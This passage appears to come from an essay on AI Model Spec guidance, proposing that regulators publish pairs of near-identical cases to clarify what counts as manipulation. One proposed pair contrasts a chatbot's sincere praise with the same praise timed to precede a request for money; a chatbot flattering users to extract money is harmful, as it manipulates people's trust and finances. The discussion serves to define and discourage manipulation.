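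Harder examples could supply some of the missing clarity. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do when a case is difficult. It could learn more from pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. One pair could compare a real deadline that the seller announced a month ago with a real deadline that he kept quiet about until the last two hours. Another could compare a chatbot's sincere praise with the same praise timed to precede a request for money. Regulators could publish such pairs in their guidelines, and people who disagree about what manipulation is might still agree on which case in each pair is worse.
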